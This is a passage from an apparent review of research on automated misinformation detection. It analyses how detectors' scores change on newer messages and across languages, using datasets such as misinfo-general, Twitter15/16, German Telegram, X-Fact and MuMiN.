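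Lu and Setiawan also tested whether names alone trigger an answer. Without any evidence, the model recognised 42% of the true claims, but only 13% when placeholders replaced the names. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had memorised how events turned out. However, removing the names also makes many claims unanswerable, so even a model that had not memorised the outcomes could do worse. Results from an older model that could not have learned the outcomes give their explanation some support, because they moved in the opposite direction.

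New datasets can still have the same flaws as older ones. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes data from a competition in which systems rewrite social media posts as clear claims. Many test posts had near-copies in the data available for training, including an identical post about Mike Pence unfollowing Donald Trump. For a sizeable share of the test posts, a program could find the most similar post in that data and reuse its answer.

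Anyone who compared a few test posts with their closest matches in the training data would notice this. Thibault and colleagues recommend that researchers read at least 25 examples their detector classified correctly and 25 it classified incorrectly. They think this would have exposed the unanswerable claims in most of the datasets they examined, and it would probably take less than a day.

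## Detectors tested on later messages

A deployed detector runs on messages newer than its training data. Researchers can simulate this with a chronological split, or by labelling a new sample months or years later. Scores usually fall in these tests, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, the Chinese platform Weibo and news articles. Only two experiments use Telegram, and none seem to use WhatsApp.

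### Why scores fall

Suppose a detector learned from posts written in spring, when Northside Alert's water scare was at its height. Three kinds of change could lower its score by autumn:

- **New topics.** The channel now posts about a phone mast, and the training data contained nothing about masts.
- **New wording or tactics.** The channel still claims that the water is contaminated, but it now hints at this in a caption under a photograph, or adds a link to a genuine newspaper report.
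- **A new mix of classes.** Posts of each kind read as they did before, but misinformation now makes up 2% of them instead of 10%.

If the base rate of misinformation is lower in the later messages, precision and F1 can fall even if the detector works as well as before. A drop in F1 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the detector got worse or misinformation became rarer.

These changes often happen together. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, compared statements that PolitiFact checked between 2010 and 2024. In the first five years, most statements came from politicians, accurate and inaccurate statements were fairly evenly balanced, and the tone was neutral or positive. In the last five, most came from social networks and other online sources, the tone was more negative, and there was much more misinformation.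 Changes in what PolitiFact chose to check may explain some of this.

New wording is the hardest change to study, because researchers first have to find posts that make an old claim in new words. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) searched for posts using three to five keywords from each fact-check. The search would have missed any version of a theory that contained none of those keywords.

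### Deterioration and the gain from newer data

A detector has deteriorated if it scores lower on later messages than on messages from the period it was trained on. Researchers measure this by testing the same model on messages from both periods. Whether a model trained on newer data would do better is a separate question, which they answer by testing the older and newer models on messages from the same period.

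The misinfo-general benchmark allows both comparisons. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova built it from 4.2 million news articles that 488 publishers released between 2017 and 2022. Each article has a source-level label based on its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. The team trained a separate model on each year's articles and tested it on every year. These are the MCC scores for 2018 to 2022:

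| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2020 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2022 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The model trained on 2018 articles scores 0.42 on articles from that year but 0.37 on articles from 2022 (top row). Replacing it with a model trained on 2022 articles raises the 2022 score to 0.46 (last column).

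Using training data closer in date to the test articles cannot explain all of this gain. On articles from 2019, the models trained on data from 2020, 2021 and 2022 all did better than the model trained on 2019 data. The later collections seem to be better training material even for older articles. The team notes that the scores closely follow the number of publishers that the training and test years have in common.

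Over the ten pairs in the table where the test year is later than the training year, MCC falls by only 0.02 on average. The study's headline result for time is a much larger drop, from 0.46 to 0.33, but it also includes tests on years before the training year. On articles from 2017, for example, models trained on later articles scored only 0.26 to 0.34. Poor results on older articles are weak evidence of how a detector will perform on newer ones.

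The benchmark also has separate tests for other kinds of change:

| What was missing from the training data | MCC on familiar material | MCC on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| An event (the COVID-19 pandemic) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The model did no worse on articles about the pandemic, although its training data contained none. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about COVID-19 much as they had written about earlier events.

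This also limits what the benchmark can show about misinformation. A publisher's label never changes and its style changes slowly, so a model can keep its score from year to year by recognising publishers' styles. That doesn't help it judge a new rumour from an unknown account. The labels are also only a rough guide to whether an individual article is credible. The team read 157 articles from publishers of all kinds and judged only 30 to be non-credible, 26 of them from publishers rated unreliable.

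### Early tests, 2019 to 2022

Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, measured how well one model performed over time. Their data contained 1,129 links to stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false, and 158,951 cascades, each consisting of a tweet with one of the links and its retweets. The model, a graph neural network, used text, the spread of the tweets, and the users' profiles and activity. The team measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random false story as more suspicious than a random true one, which is 50% for guessing.

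With a random split, AUC was 92.7% for whole stories and 88.3% for single cascades. The team then trained on the oldest 80% of stories and tested on overlapping windows of later ones. AUC for whole stories fell slightly, and only after 180 days, while AUC for single cascades was down by 4% after 260 days.

These results are encouraging, but the windows held only 73 stories on average. If about 17% of those were false, as in the full dataset, each window had about 12 false stories, and an AUC of 90% would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. AUC also does not depend on the share of false stories, so the test could not measure the effect of a change in that share.

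Han, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection*, trained four models on the oldest 70% of 7,462 celebrity news stories from GossipCop and tested them on the rest. They measured results week by week for 26 weeks, with about 86 stories a week. One model used the text, one used a network of who did what to whom in the stories, one used the pattern of tweets and retweets, and the fourth combined all three. In the ordinary test, without a split by date, the text model was right 78.8% of the time and the retweet model 87.2%.

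In the first few weeks, the text model and the who-did-what model lost more accuracy than the other two. All four were fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. One would expect this pattern if the first test weeks still contained stories that had begun in the training period. The overlap with the training data would shrink as those stories died out, then change less. The paper gives the weekly scores only as a graph and does not test this explanation.

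Suprem and Pu (2022) present *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* as a response to change over time, but their experiment measures performance across datasets rather than over time. They trained models on each of nine COVID-19 datasets in turn and tested them on all nine. When training adjusted all of the model's weights, F1 averaged 0.86 on test data from the same dataset and about 0.55 on the other eight.

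All nine datasets are about the same pandemic, so new topics can explain only part of this gap. They also include tweets, headlines and full articles, labelled under different rules. The best transfer was from full articles to headlines in what appears to be the same collection, with an F1 of 0.86. A chronological split within one dataset avoids most of these differences.

### Rumours sorted by date

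Performance drops most on Twitter15 and Twitter16, where the date predicts many of the labels. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared random and chronological splits on these two datasets, on PHEME and on a collection from Weibo. For the chronological splits, they trained models on the oldest 70% of posts, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the newest 20%.

In Twitter16 and the Weibo data, the rumours and the other posts come from entirely different periods. Splitting by date would have left some sets with only one class, so the team sorted each class by date and split it separately. The table below shows the results for BERT, a language model from 2018. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's error counts and refer to the random split.

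| Dataset | Macro F1, random split | Macro F1, chronological split | Accuracy on all test posts | Accuracy without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 92% | 89% |
| Twitter16 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 94% | 93% |
| PHEME | 0.85 | 0.74 | 87% | 86% |
| Weibo | 0.91 | 0.88 | 93% | 92% |

In the random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts differed from a training post by a few words at most, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. These near-copies, which Mu and colleagues emphasise, explain little of the gap in accuracy between the random and chronological splits. Without them, accuracy in the random split would still be 89%, compared with 57% in the chronological split.

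Most of the loss must therefore have other causes, such as test posts that describe familiar events in different words. Results on PHEME support this explanation. When the team held out one event at a time, regardless of its date, BERT's F1 was 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 of the chronological split. An unfamiliar event lowered the score even when the training data included later events.

The mix of classes seems to matter much less here. On Twitter15, the team also tried a chronological split that kept the share of rumours the same in the training and test data. BERT's F1 was 0.53 with or without this constraint.

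In a second study, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on later posts and also trained them on the newest posts and tested them on the oldest. On Weibo 20, a collection from 2016 to 2020, BERT was right 92% of the time with a random split, 74% on later posts and 90% on earlier ones. On the older Weibo 16, it did better on later posts (89%) than on earlier ones (81%). The loss of accuracy evidently depends on which stories fall into which period, so one chronological split is a weak basis for predicting how quickly a detector's accuracy will fall.

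Both studies show how far a random split overstates performance on new rumours. They do not directly measure how much detectors deteriorate over time, because the random and chronological splits differ in both training and test data. Even the chronological scores may be too high, since BERT had been trained on text written after the rumours. Lu and Setiawan note that no dataset with dated evidence yet covers claims made after a language model's training cut-off.

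### German Telegram messages after 2021

The most useful test on a messaging platform is by Pustet, Steffen and Mihaljević (2024), in *Detection of Conspiracy Theories Beyond Keyword Bias in German-Language Telegram*. They trained a German version of BERT on messages posted between March 2020 and December 2021 in about 100 public channels that opposed pandemic measures. The labels show whether a message expresses belief in a conspiracy theory, which is related to misinformation but not the same.

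The team then labelled two random samples of later messages, each of 1,000 before they removed very short ones. F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.72 and then to 0.67. They attribute the lower score on the second sample to its longer time span and wider range of topics. The published figures suggest a simpler explanation:

| | Original test | December 2021 to March 2022 | April 2022 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
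| Share of conspiracy messages | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| F1 expected from the new share alone | | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row assumes that recall and the false positive rate stayed at their original values and that only the share of conspiracy messages changed. The precision formula then gives a precision of 0.54 for the first later sample, which results in an F1 of 0.63. The model did better than this on the first later sample and almost exactly as calculated on the second, so the change in class mix is enough to account for the whole drop in F1.

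This does not prove that the model performed equally well on later messages. The later samples contain only 84 and 88 conspiracy messages, so the recall figures have margins of error of eight to ten percentage points. The channels also changed, with only 66 of the 1,021 in the first sample and 46 of the 450 in the second appearing in the training data. The harmless messages in the later samples may have been easier to recognise.

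In the other Telegram experiment, Bazdyrev's test on war posts, the share of posts in each class also changed. Publishing recall and the false positive rate for each period would show how much of the drop comes from that change.

### Which features last longer

Language models predict newer text less well partly because the names in it change. *Mind the Gap* (2021) compared two models trained on German news, an outdated one and a control whose training data included the test period. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 15% higher for the outdated model. The gap grew as the test articles became more recent, especially for proper nouns.

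On Weibo, readers' comments held up better than the posts themselves. Mu and colleagues trained models on different parts of the data, with these accuracies:

| Input | Weibo 16, random split | Weibo 16, later posts | Weibo 20, random split | Weibo 20, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the post | 92% | 89% | 92% | 74% |
| Comments only | 93% | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| Post and comments | 96% | 95% | 96% | 85% |
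| Account profile only | 89% | 94% | 77% | 70% |

On later posts in Weibo 20, a detector that used the comments did no better when it also used the text of the post. Comments on false rumours often contain words such as "false", "really?" and "truth", which people can use about any subject. The detector relies partly on corrections that users have already written, so it can't flag a rumour until those users have seen it. Posts in Weibo 16 had 804 comments on average.

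The account profiles may have worked well partly because of how the datasets were built. The harmless posts come from mainstream media accounts, which probably have more followers than most people who spread rumours. On Twitter15, which has four classes, profiles alone were 38% accurate with a random split and 37.5% accurate on later tweets. These results are stable but not very useful, since guessing would give about 25%.

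In a set of 2,374 tweets, a model that used only the pictures also did worse on later tweets, with accuracy falling from 73% to 66%. About 71% of all the tweets belong to one class, so the later result is probably no better than always choosing that class. The team found that rumours about the same event, such as a plane crash, often come with similar pictures.

Monti's and Han's results suggest that detectors stay accurate for longer when they use patterns of spread rather than text, but this depends on the model. On Twitter15, a graph network that combined the text of tweets with the network of replies scored 84%, but only 42% on later tweets. Because it used the text, it could learn the same event-related words as a text-only model.

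Patterns of spread also take time to form. Monti and colleagues needed about two hours of tweets and retweets to reach an AUC above 90% for whole stories. A fact-checker might first rank posts by their text, then update the ranking as the posts spread.

A detector can recognise a source's style for years, but only if that source was in its training data. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher in each class, the drop in MCC on unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. Adding publishers is therefore likely to help more than adding articles from the same ones.

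### Retraining, abstaining and fresh labels

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (Matos, Lima and colleagues, 2026) tested it. The team matched fact-checks to transcripts of videos by Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, to locate 2,355 of his false claims. Each model had to pick out the short segments that contained a false claim. The team retrained each model every month, using data from either the previous six months or all earlier months, and tested it on the next month.

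With randomly mixed months, the best macro F1 was 0.68. In the monthly tests, it ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Fewer than 1% of segments contain a labelled claim, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 0.5. Every version, including those retrained on all earlier months, did worse in the second half of 2022.

That period included a presidential election, and the number of false claims rose sharply as it approached. A higher share of false claims would normally raise F1, so the class mix is an unlikely cause. New campaign claims are a more likely one, since even last month's data would not contain them. If so, regular retraining is least effective during an election, when fact-checkers probably need the detector most.

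Labelling errors may also have contributed. Aos Fatos, the fact-checking organisation that compiled the claims, links each one to a single source even if Bolsonaro repeated it many times. Matos and colleagues counted every unmatched segment as harmless, so a model that correctly recognised an old claim in a later video could have been marked wrong.

Training on a six-month window instead of all earlier months made little difference for one of the two language models tested. A short window drops outdated examples, but it also drops old rumours that may return. The backward test on Weibo 20 suggests that some rumours do return.

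Frequent retraining helps less with news articles. On 2022 articles in misinfo-general, a model trained on 2021 articles scored 0.45 and one trained on 2022 articles scored 0.46. A publisher-based detector could probably go a year without retraining, but that doesn't mean a detector of individual rumours could.

A detector can abstain on unfamiliar messages instead of being retrained at once. Suprem and Pu group the training examples into clusters by their embeddings. The detector abstains if a new item is too far from every cluster, or if the predicted label differs from that of the nearest cluster. For a model trained on CoAID, this raised the average F1 on the other eight datasets from 0.60 to 0.66. F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on one set of articles but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on another.

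The higher scores exclude the items that the detector abstained on, which still have to be handled some other way. Suprem and Pu propose having people label these items or giving them weak labels, then using them for training. This would direct annotators to the messages that the old data cover worst.

Continual learning updates an existing model with new examples instead of retraining it from scratch. This takes less computation, but the model can lose what it learned from older data. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) instead proposes a detector trained on dated articles and designed to classify future ones. Neither approach can supply labels for new rumours.

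Fresh weak labels could fill part of that gap, but none of these experiments measures how much accuracy they restore. Labels matched to fact-checks are available only after fact-checkers publish their findings, and source-level labels favour detectors that recognise familiar sources.

Researchers could use the German Telegram data to test directly how much newer training data helps. They could add weakly labelled messages from early 2022 to the training data, then compare models trained with and without them on the hand-labelled messages from April 2022 onwards. Because both models would be tested on the same messages, differences in topics or class mix would not affect the comparison.

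## Detectors tested in other languages

Labelled claims are plentiful in a few languages and scarce in most, so a detector trained in one language that also worked in others would be very useful. Such transfer works to some extent, but most tests change the topics, fact-checkers and labelling rules along with the language, so a lower score is only weak evidence that the change of language caused the drop.

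### How one detector can read several languages

The usual tool is a multilingual text encoder, a language model that turns text in many languages into the same kind of embedding. XLM-R, a widely used one, was trained to predict hidden words in unlabelled text from 100 languages, with one vocabulary of word pieces and one set of weights for all of them. As a result, sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar embeddings across languages.

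In a simple detector, the probability for a message *x* with embedding *h(x)* is

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

Suppose that German examples determined *w* and *b*, and that *x′* is a Portuguese translation of *x*. The values that go into σ for the two messages differ by at most

$$\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert$$

If a Portuguese message and a German one have similar embeddings, the detector will give them similar probabilities of being misinformation, even though its training included no labelled Portuguese messages. Shortcuts carry over in the same way, so a detector that treats the German word for "contaminated" as a sign of misinformation will probably do the same with the Portuguese word.

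Encoders work less well for some languages. *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024), a survey of 106 papers, reports that encoders have too few word pieces for languages with little training text, and that transfer depends heavily on how similar the languages are. Developers can avoid part of the problem by translating new messages into the detector's language, or by training on translated labelled examples.

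How much must transfer between languages depends on the task. If the Northside Alert post appeared in Portuguese, a program could search for a German fact-check of the same claim, which requires only that the embeddings preserve meaning across languages. A truth classifier also needs the features that predict falsehood in Germany to predict it in Brazil, which is a much stronger assumption. A manipulation detector flags rhetoric such as "The papers are silent", whether or not the claim about contaminated water is true. Scare tactics exist in every language, but annotators may disagree about which ones count as manipulation.

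### New fact-checkers and new languages in X-Fact

Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *X-FACT*, built the best-known test of truth classifiers across languages. It has 31,189 claims in 25 languages, from websites that publish fact-checks in languages other than English. The training data cover 13 languages, and 29% of the training claims are in Portuguese. The dataset has three separate test sets:

| Test | Claims | Languages | Fact-checking sites |
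|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3,826 | the 13 training languages | same as in training |
| New sites | 2,368 | five of the training languages | new |
| New languages | 3,381 | 12 others | new |

The best model on the test with familiar sites and languages used mBERT, an older multilingual encoder, to read each claim with five Google search snippets and details such as the name of the fact-checking site. Its macro F1 on that test was 41.9% across seven labels, which ranged from "true" to "false" and included two for unclear cases. The score fell to 15.4% on new sites and 16.0% on new languages. Always answering "false" would score between 7% and 11%.

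Testing on new sites therefore removed most of the model's advantage, and testing on new languages did not lower the score further. The model had probably learned which subjects and phrases went with which rating at particular sites. On the familiar test, a version that read only the claim scored 38.2%, one that also read random, irrelevant snippets scored 37.5%, and one that read relevant snippets scored only 38.9%.

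The 12 languages count as new only because the training data had no labelled claims in them. Most have close relatives among the training languages. French is related to Portuguese and Spanish, Dutch to German, Azerbaijani to Turkish, and Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi and Punjabi to Hindi. Transfer to a language without such relatives could be harder.

### What later models score

Two later studies used the same three tests. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared XLM-R with mT5, another multilingual model, and with several larger language models. *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the snippets with longer passages from the full web pages. Its program splits each page where the topic changes and picks the five passages closest to the claim.

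| Model | Familiar | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, snippets (Gupta and Srikumar) | 41.9% | 15.4% | 16.0% |
| mT5, snippets (Shcharbakova and colleagues) | 47.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| XLM-R, snippets (Shcharbakova and colleagues) | 57.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| Llama, snippets (Kumar and colleagues) | 40% | 26% | 22% |
| Llama, longer passages (Kumar and colleagues) | 67% | 41% | 30% |
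| Llama, longer passages translated into English (Kumar and colleagues) | 65% | 41% | 36% |

The best result on new languages is still XLM-R's 43.2%, but it needs replication. No other model that read snippets scored above 22% on that test, and it is not obvious why XLM-R should do twice as well.

Shcharbakova and colleagues also report that language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored at most 16.9% on the familiar test, and they suggest that smaller specialised models may suit this task better. That conclusion is doubtful, because the training setup is a more likely explanation for the models' low scores than their size. Their fine-tuned Qwen model was right 39.5% of the time with snippets, about the same as always answering "false" (38%). Their fine-tuned Llama model scored 14.3% with the claims and snippets, while the one Kumar and colleagues trained scored 40%.

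The scores with longer passages have a different weakness, because the web pages include fact-checkers' own articles. In one Hindi example from Kumar and colleagues, the chosen passage contains the conclusion that the story is misleading. A system that finds such a verdict is useful, but its score doesn't show how well it would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

### Fact-checkers, label rules and missing classes

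In these later results, too, moving to new fact-checking sites lowered scores more than moving to new languages. XLM-R's score fell 10 points on new sites and another 4 on new languages. Llama's score with longer passages fell 26 points and then another 11. With translation, it fell 24 and then another 5, but the translated version also used a different program to select passages, so translation alone may not explain the difference.

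However, subtracting one score from another does not isolate the effect of language, because the three tests contain different mixes of labels. Kumar and colleagues give the counts:

| Label | Familiar | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 851 | 329 | 332 |
| Mostly true | 300 | 0 | 73 |
| Partly true or misleading | 858 | 769 | 772 |
| Mostly false | 159 | 0 | 415 |
| False | 1,464 | 1,109 | 1,471 |
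| Hard to categorise | 106 | 150 | 264 |
| Other | 88 | 11 | 54 |

On the new-sites test, the 11 claims labelled "other" count as much towards macro F1 as the 1,109 false ones. The two missing classes may matter even more. If a detector labels a single claim "mostly true", a standard scoring program can add that class to the average with an F1 of zero. A detector with an F1 of 0.60 on each of the five classes that do occur would then score

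$$\frac{5 \times 0.60 + 2 \times 0}{7} \approx 0.43$$

if it used both missing labels at least once.

Something like this seems to have happened in the original study. On the new-sites test, always answering "false" gives an F1 of 0.638 for that class and zero for the others. The average over the five classes present is 12.8%, but Gupta and Srikumar report 10.6%, which is the average over six. If the detectors' scores have the same problem, the new-sites results are too low. The comparison would then overstate how much scores drop with new fact-checkers and understate how much they drop with new languages.

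Labelling rules also differ between sites. Gupta and Srikumar had to translate each site's ratings and fit them to a common scale. When a politician claimed that social security takes 57% of the budget, a Brazilian site rated the claim "exaggerated", which became "partly true" on the common scale. Another site might have rated the same claim false. If two sites labelled 20 of every 100 claims differently, a detector that perfectly reproduced one site's labels would be only 80% accurate on the other's, even if both sites published in the same language.

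When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English claims from PolitiFact to their training data, the best score on new languages fell from 16.7% to 14.4%. They suggest that the score fell because PolitiFact's claims are mostly political, while theirs cover general subjects.

### Forty-one languages but no language test

Nielsen and McConville (2022), in *MuMiN*, linked 12,914 fact-checked claims in 41 languages to about 26,000 Twitter threads. They tested two tasks, classifying the claims and classifying the tweets about them. The text model was LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, and the graph model was a version of GraphSAGE that also used replies, users and other connections. These are the macro F1 scores on the largest version of the dataset:

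| Task | Text | Graph | Always answering "misinformation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 57.90% | 59.80% | 48.13% |
| Tweets | 52.80% | 61.45% | 48.87% |

The graph model's 61.45% and the text model's 57.90% can't be compared directly because they come from different tasks. The graph model led by nearly nine points on tweets but only two on claims. On the medium-sized version of the dataset, the text model did better on tweets, with 57.45% against 54.10%, so it is uncertain whether the network helps.

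The test data contain different events from the training data. This is a sensible precaution, because the graph model's score on tweets rose to 79.80% with a random split. But Nielsen and McConville did not hold out any languages, so the results do not measure transfer between them. The dataset is also poorly suited to such a test, because 96% of the roughly 1,300 claims in the test set are misinformation, which leaves about 53 factual claims for 41 languages.

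### Finding a fact-check in another language

Nielsen and McConville had to match texts across languages to link tweets to claims. They tried a multilingual encoder on the original texts and an English encoder on machine translations, and the translations worked far better. The multilingual encoder "seemed to 'collapse'" on languages such as Thai, Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Malayalam, which probably means it gave very different texts similar embeddings.

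The paper gives no accuracy figures for this comparison, but it does give scores for a simpler task, sorting 1,000 verdicts from fact-checkers into "misinformation", "factual" and "other". An English model that read translations had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a multilingual model that read the originals. The multilingual model reached 0.85 only after the researchers translated its training examples into 65 languages.

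Weak matching in Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Malayalam would be a serious problem for WhatsApp tiplines in India. A tipline can answer a Tamil message with an existing Hindi fact-check only if its program can match the two. The study of the 2019 election tipline did not test matching in each language. Encoders have improved since *MuMiN*, and Kalkbrenner's team used one that paired Russian and English messages with German claims. Even so, a program could score well on average and still fail in one language, so a tipline should test each language separately.

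Even accurate translation would not prevent false matches like those in the German Telegram data. *MuMiN* matches a claim that a photograph shows Aung San Suu Kyi's arrest during Myanmar's 2021 coup with a news report that the army had detained her. The report is accurate even if the photograph shows something else. The pair's similarity score was 0.75, which is above the lowest of the dataset's three thresholds (0.70) but below the highest (0.80). Using the highest threshold would exclude the pair, but it would also cut the number of claims from 12,914 to 2,183.

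A proper test of matching posts to fact-checks needs posts that people have paired with the correct fact-check, including pairs where the two are in different languages. Shcharbakova and colleagues mention one possible source, MultiClaim, which has 28,000 social media posts in 27 languages. The key measure would be how often the correct fact-check is among the first few results, reported separately for same-language and cross-language pairs.

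### Conspiracy messages in English and Spanish

Two competitions used Telegram messages in more than one language, but neither required detectors to judge whether a claim was true. *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024* (Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 5,000 English and 5,000 Spanish messages about COVID-19, all from channels that opposed mainstream views. Detectors had to separate messages that alleged a secret plot from those that only criticised public health policy. A message that only criticises policy can still contain false figures, so the task tests how well detectors recognise conspiracy narratives.

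Each language had 4,000 messages for training and 1,000 for testing. The best MCC was 0.839 in English and 0.743 in Spanish. This gap is probably too large to be chance. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026) reports that 345 of the 1,000 English test messages are conspiratorial, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 for an MCC around 0.8.

The winning teams trained on Spanish messages for the Spanish test, so the gap still does not measure transfer. The messages also differ in length. The median is 65 words in English and 98 in Spanish, although a few very long English messages raise the English average to 265. One team prompted a language model without training it on the labelled messages, and the model scored 0.784 in English and 0.668 in Spanish. A lack of Spanish training examples is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Spanish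 messages may be harder to classify, or language models may be worse at Spanish.

Some teams trained a single multilingual model on both English and Spanish. Two of them came second and third in Spanish, scoring 0.721 and 0.703, while the organisers' Spanish-only baseline scored 0.668. In English, they scored 0.809 and 0.797, against a baseline of 0.796. The English examples may have helped in Spanish, but these teams also used larger models than the baseline, which could account for the difference.

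Comparing a model trained on one language with the same model trained on both would help distinguish between the two explanations. *ProBel* (2026) uses this design for propaganda in Arabic and English. To measure zero-shot transfer, researchers would also have to train a model on the English messages alone and test it on the Spanish ones. The PAN overview reports no score for that test.

### Manipulation in Ukrainian and Russian

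*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition with 9,557 posts from Ukrainian news and political channels on Telegram. Media experts labelled the posts for ten manipulation techniques, including appeals to fear and loaded language. The best system had a macro F1 of 0.494 for naming the techniques and an F1 of 0.641 for locating the manipulative passages.

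Results varied widely by manipulation technique. In *Hidden Persuasion*, Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) describe the system that came second in naming techniques. Its F1 was 0.78 for loaded language, the most common technique, but only 0.22 for bandwagon appeals, which urge people to believe something because others do. They looked for manipulation whether or not the facts supported the claim, so a true post with emotional wording could count as manipulative.

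The posts are in two languages, and manipulation is more common in one of them:

| Language | Posts | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 5,292 | 3,274 (62%) |
| Russian | 4,265 | 3,222 (76%) |

A detector could therefore use language as a shortcut. If it raised its estimate for every Russian post, regardless of its rhetoric, it would be right more often than if it ignored the language. On a set of Russian posts about cooking or football, the same shortcut would cause false alarms. Kyslyi and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two languages, so the size of this effect is unknown. Posts from the same channel and period can also appear in both the training and test data.

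Even so, these data would allow a better transfer experiment than X-Fact, since the posts come from one country's channels and media experts labelled them all with the same list of techniques. The training data contain 1,675 Russian and 2,147 Ukrainian posts. Researchers could train one detector on the Russian posts and another on 1,675 of the Ukrainian ones, with the same share of manipulative posts in each set, then test both on the 3,145 Ukrainian posts in the test data. The difference between the scores would show how much performance drops when a detector is trained in the other language, although differences in what people write about in each language could also affect it. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related, so the drop would probably be larger for most other pairs.

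### Where labelled data are missing

Wang and colleagues found that 83% of the papers on misinformation detection from 2016 to 2023 dealt with a single well-resourced language. They counted only English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Mandarin as well-resourced, so Portuguese, Russian and Hindi count as low-resource despite having hundreds of millions of speakers.

The survey lists 34 public datasets that include at least one low-resource language, ranging from 220 items in Danish to almost 50,000 in Bangla. Only nine consist entirely of social media posts, while most of the others come from news and fact-checking sites. A detector trained on Bangla news articles may do badly on Bangla chat messages, so even a language with many labeled items can lack labels for the kind of text a detector will be used on.

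No dataset on the list is specifically for Russian or Ukrainian, although Russian is the main language in all three large Telegram crawls. X-Fact has 442 Russian claims, all in the new-languages test. The UNLP posts, which are newer than the survey, fill part of the gap with labels for manipulation, but they have no labels for whether claims are true. Kumar and colleagues also use RU22FACT, a set of 16,033 claims about the war in Ukraine in English, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian. Their system reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on it, but all four languages were in the training data and each claim came with a source article.

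Wang and colleagues found only one pre-trained model that researchers had tried on Turkic languages, only one for the family that includes Georgian, and none for most of the world's 143 language families. People also mix languages within one message, as in some of the political tweets in PolitiKweli, a collection in Swahili, English and a mixture of both. A test with one language per message doesn't show how well a detector handles such mixing.

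Machine translation can fill some of these gaps, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which translation cut accuracy by 23%, and another in which training on several languages consistently beat translation. Kumar and colleagues found that translation helped on new languages but not on familiar ones. These findings are compatible if translation mainly helps when a detector has no labelled examples in a language, and does harm when it has enough.

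### Separating language from everything else

To isolate the effect of language, researchers need the same claims, with the same labels, in several languages. Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) did this in *XFEVER* by translating the Wikipedia-based claims and evidence in FEVER into six languages, using professional translators for part of the test data. Detectors worked in every language, but the scores varied and were somewhat lower than in English. Since the topics and labels were the same, the drop must come from the encoder or the translation.

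FEVER's claims are much easier to translate than a post about "our tap water". A similar test for social media would need three versions of the test data. Here is an example with invented scores for a detector trained on German posts:

| Test posts | F1 |
|---|---|
| German posts | 0.70 |
| The same posts, translated into Portuguese | 0.64 |
| Posts that Brazilians wrote | 0.45 |

An ordinary transfer test would compare only the top and bottom rows and measure a loss of 0.25. The middle row shows that changing the language accounts for just 0.06 of that loss. The other 0.19 comes from differences in topics, writing habits, labels and base rates, which a better encoder would not fix.

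*UkrMeme* (2026) has the data for this comparison, though for propaganda in memes. It includes 158 English memes with their text translated into Ukrainian, and a separate set collected in Ukrainian. The English originals of the translated memes could serve as the top row.

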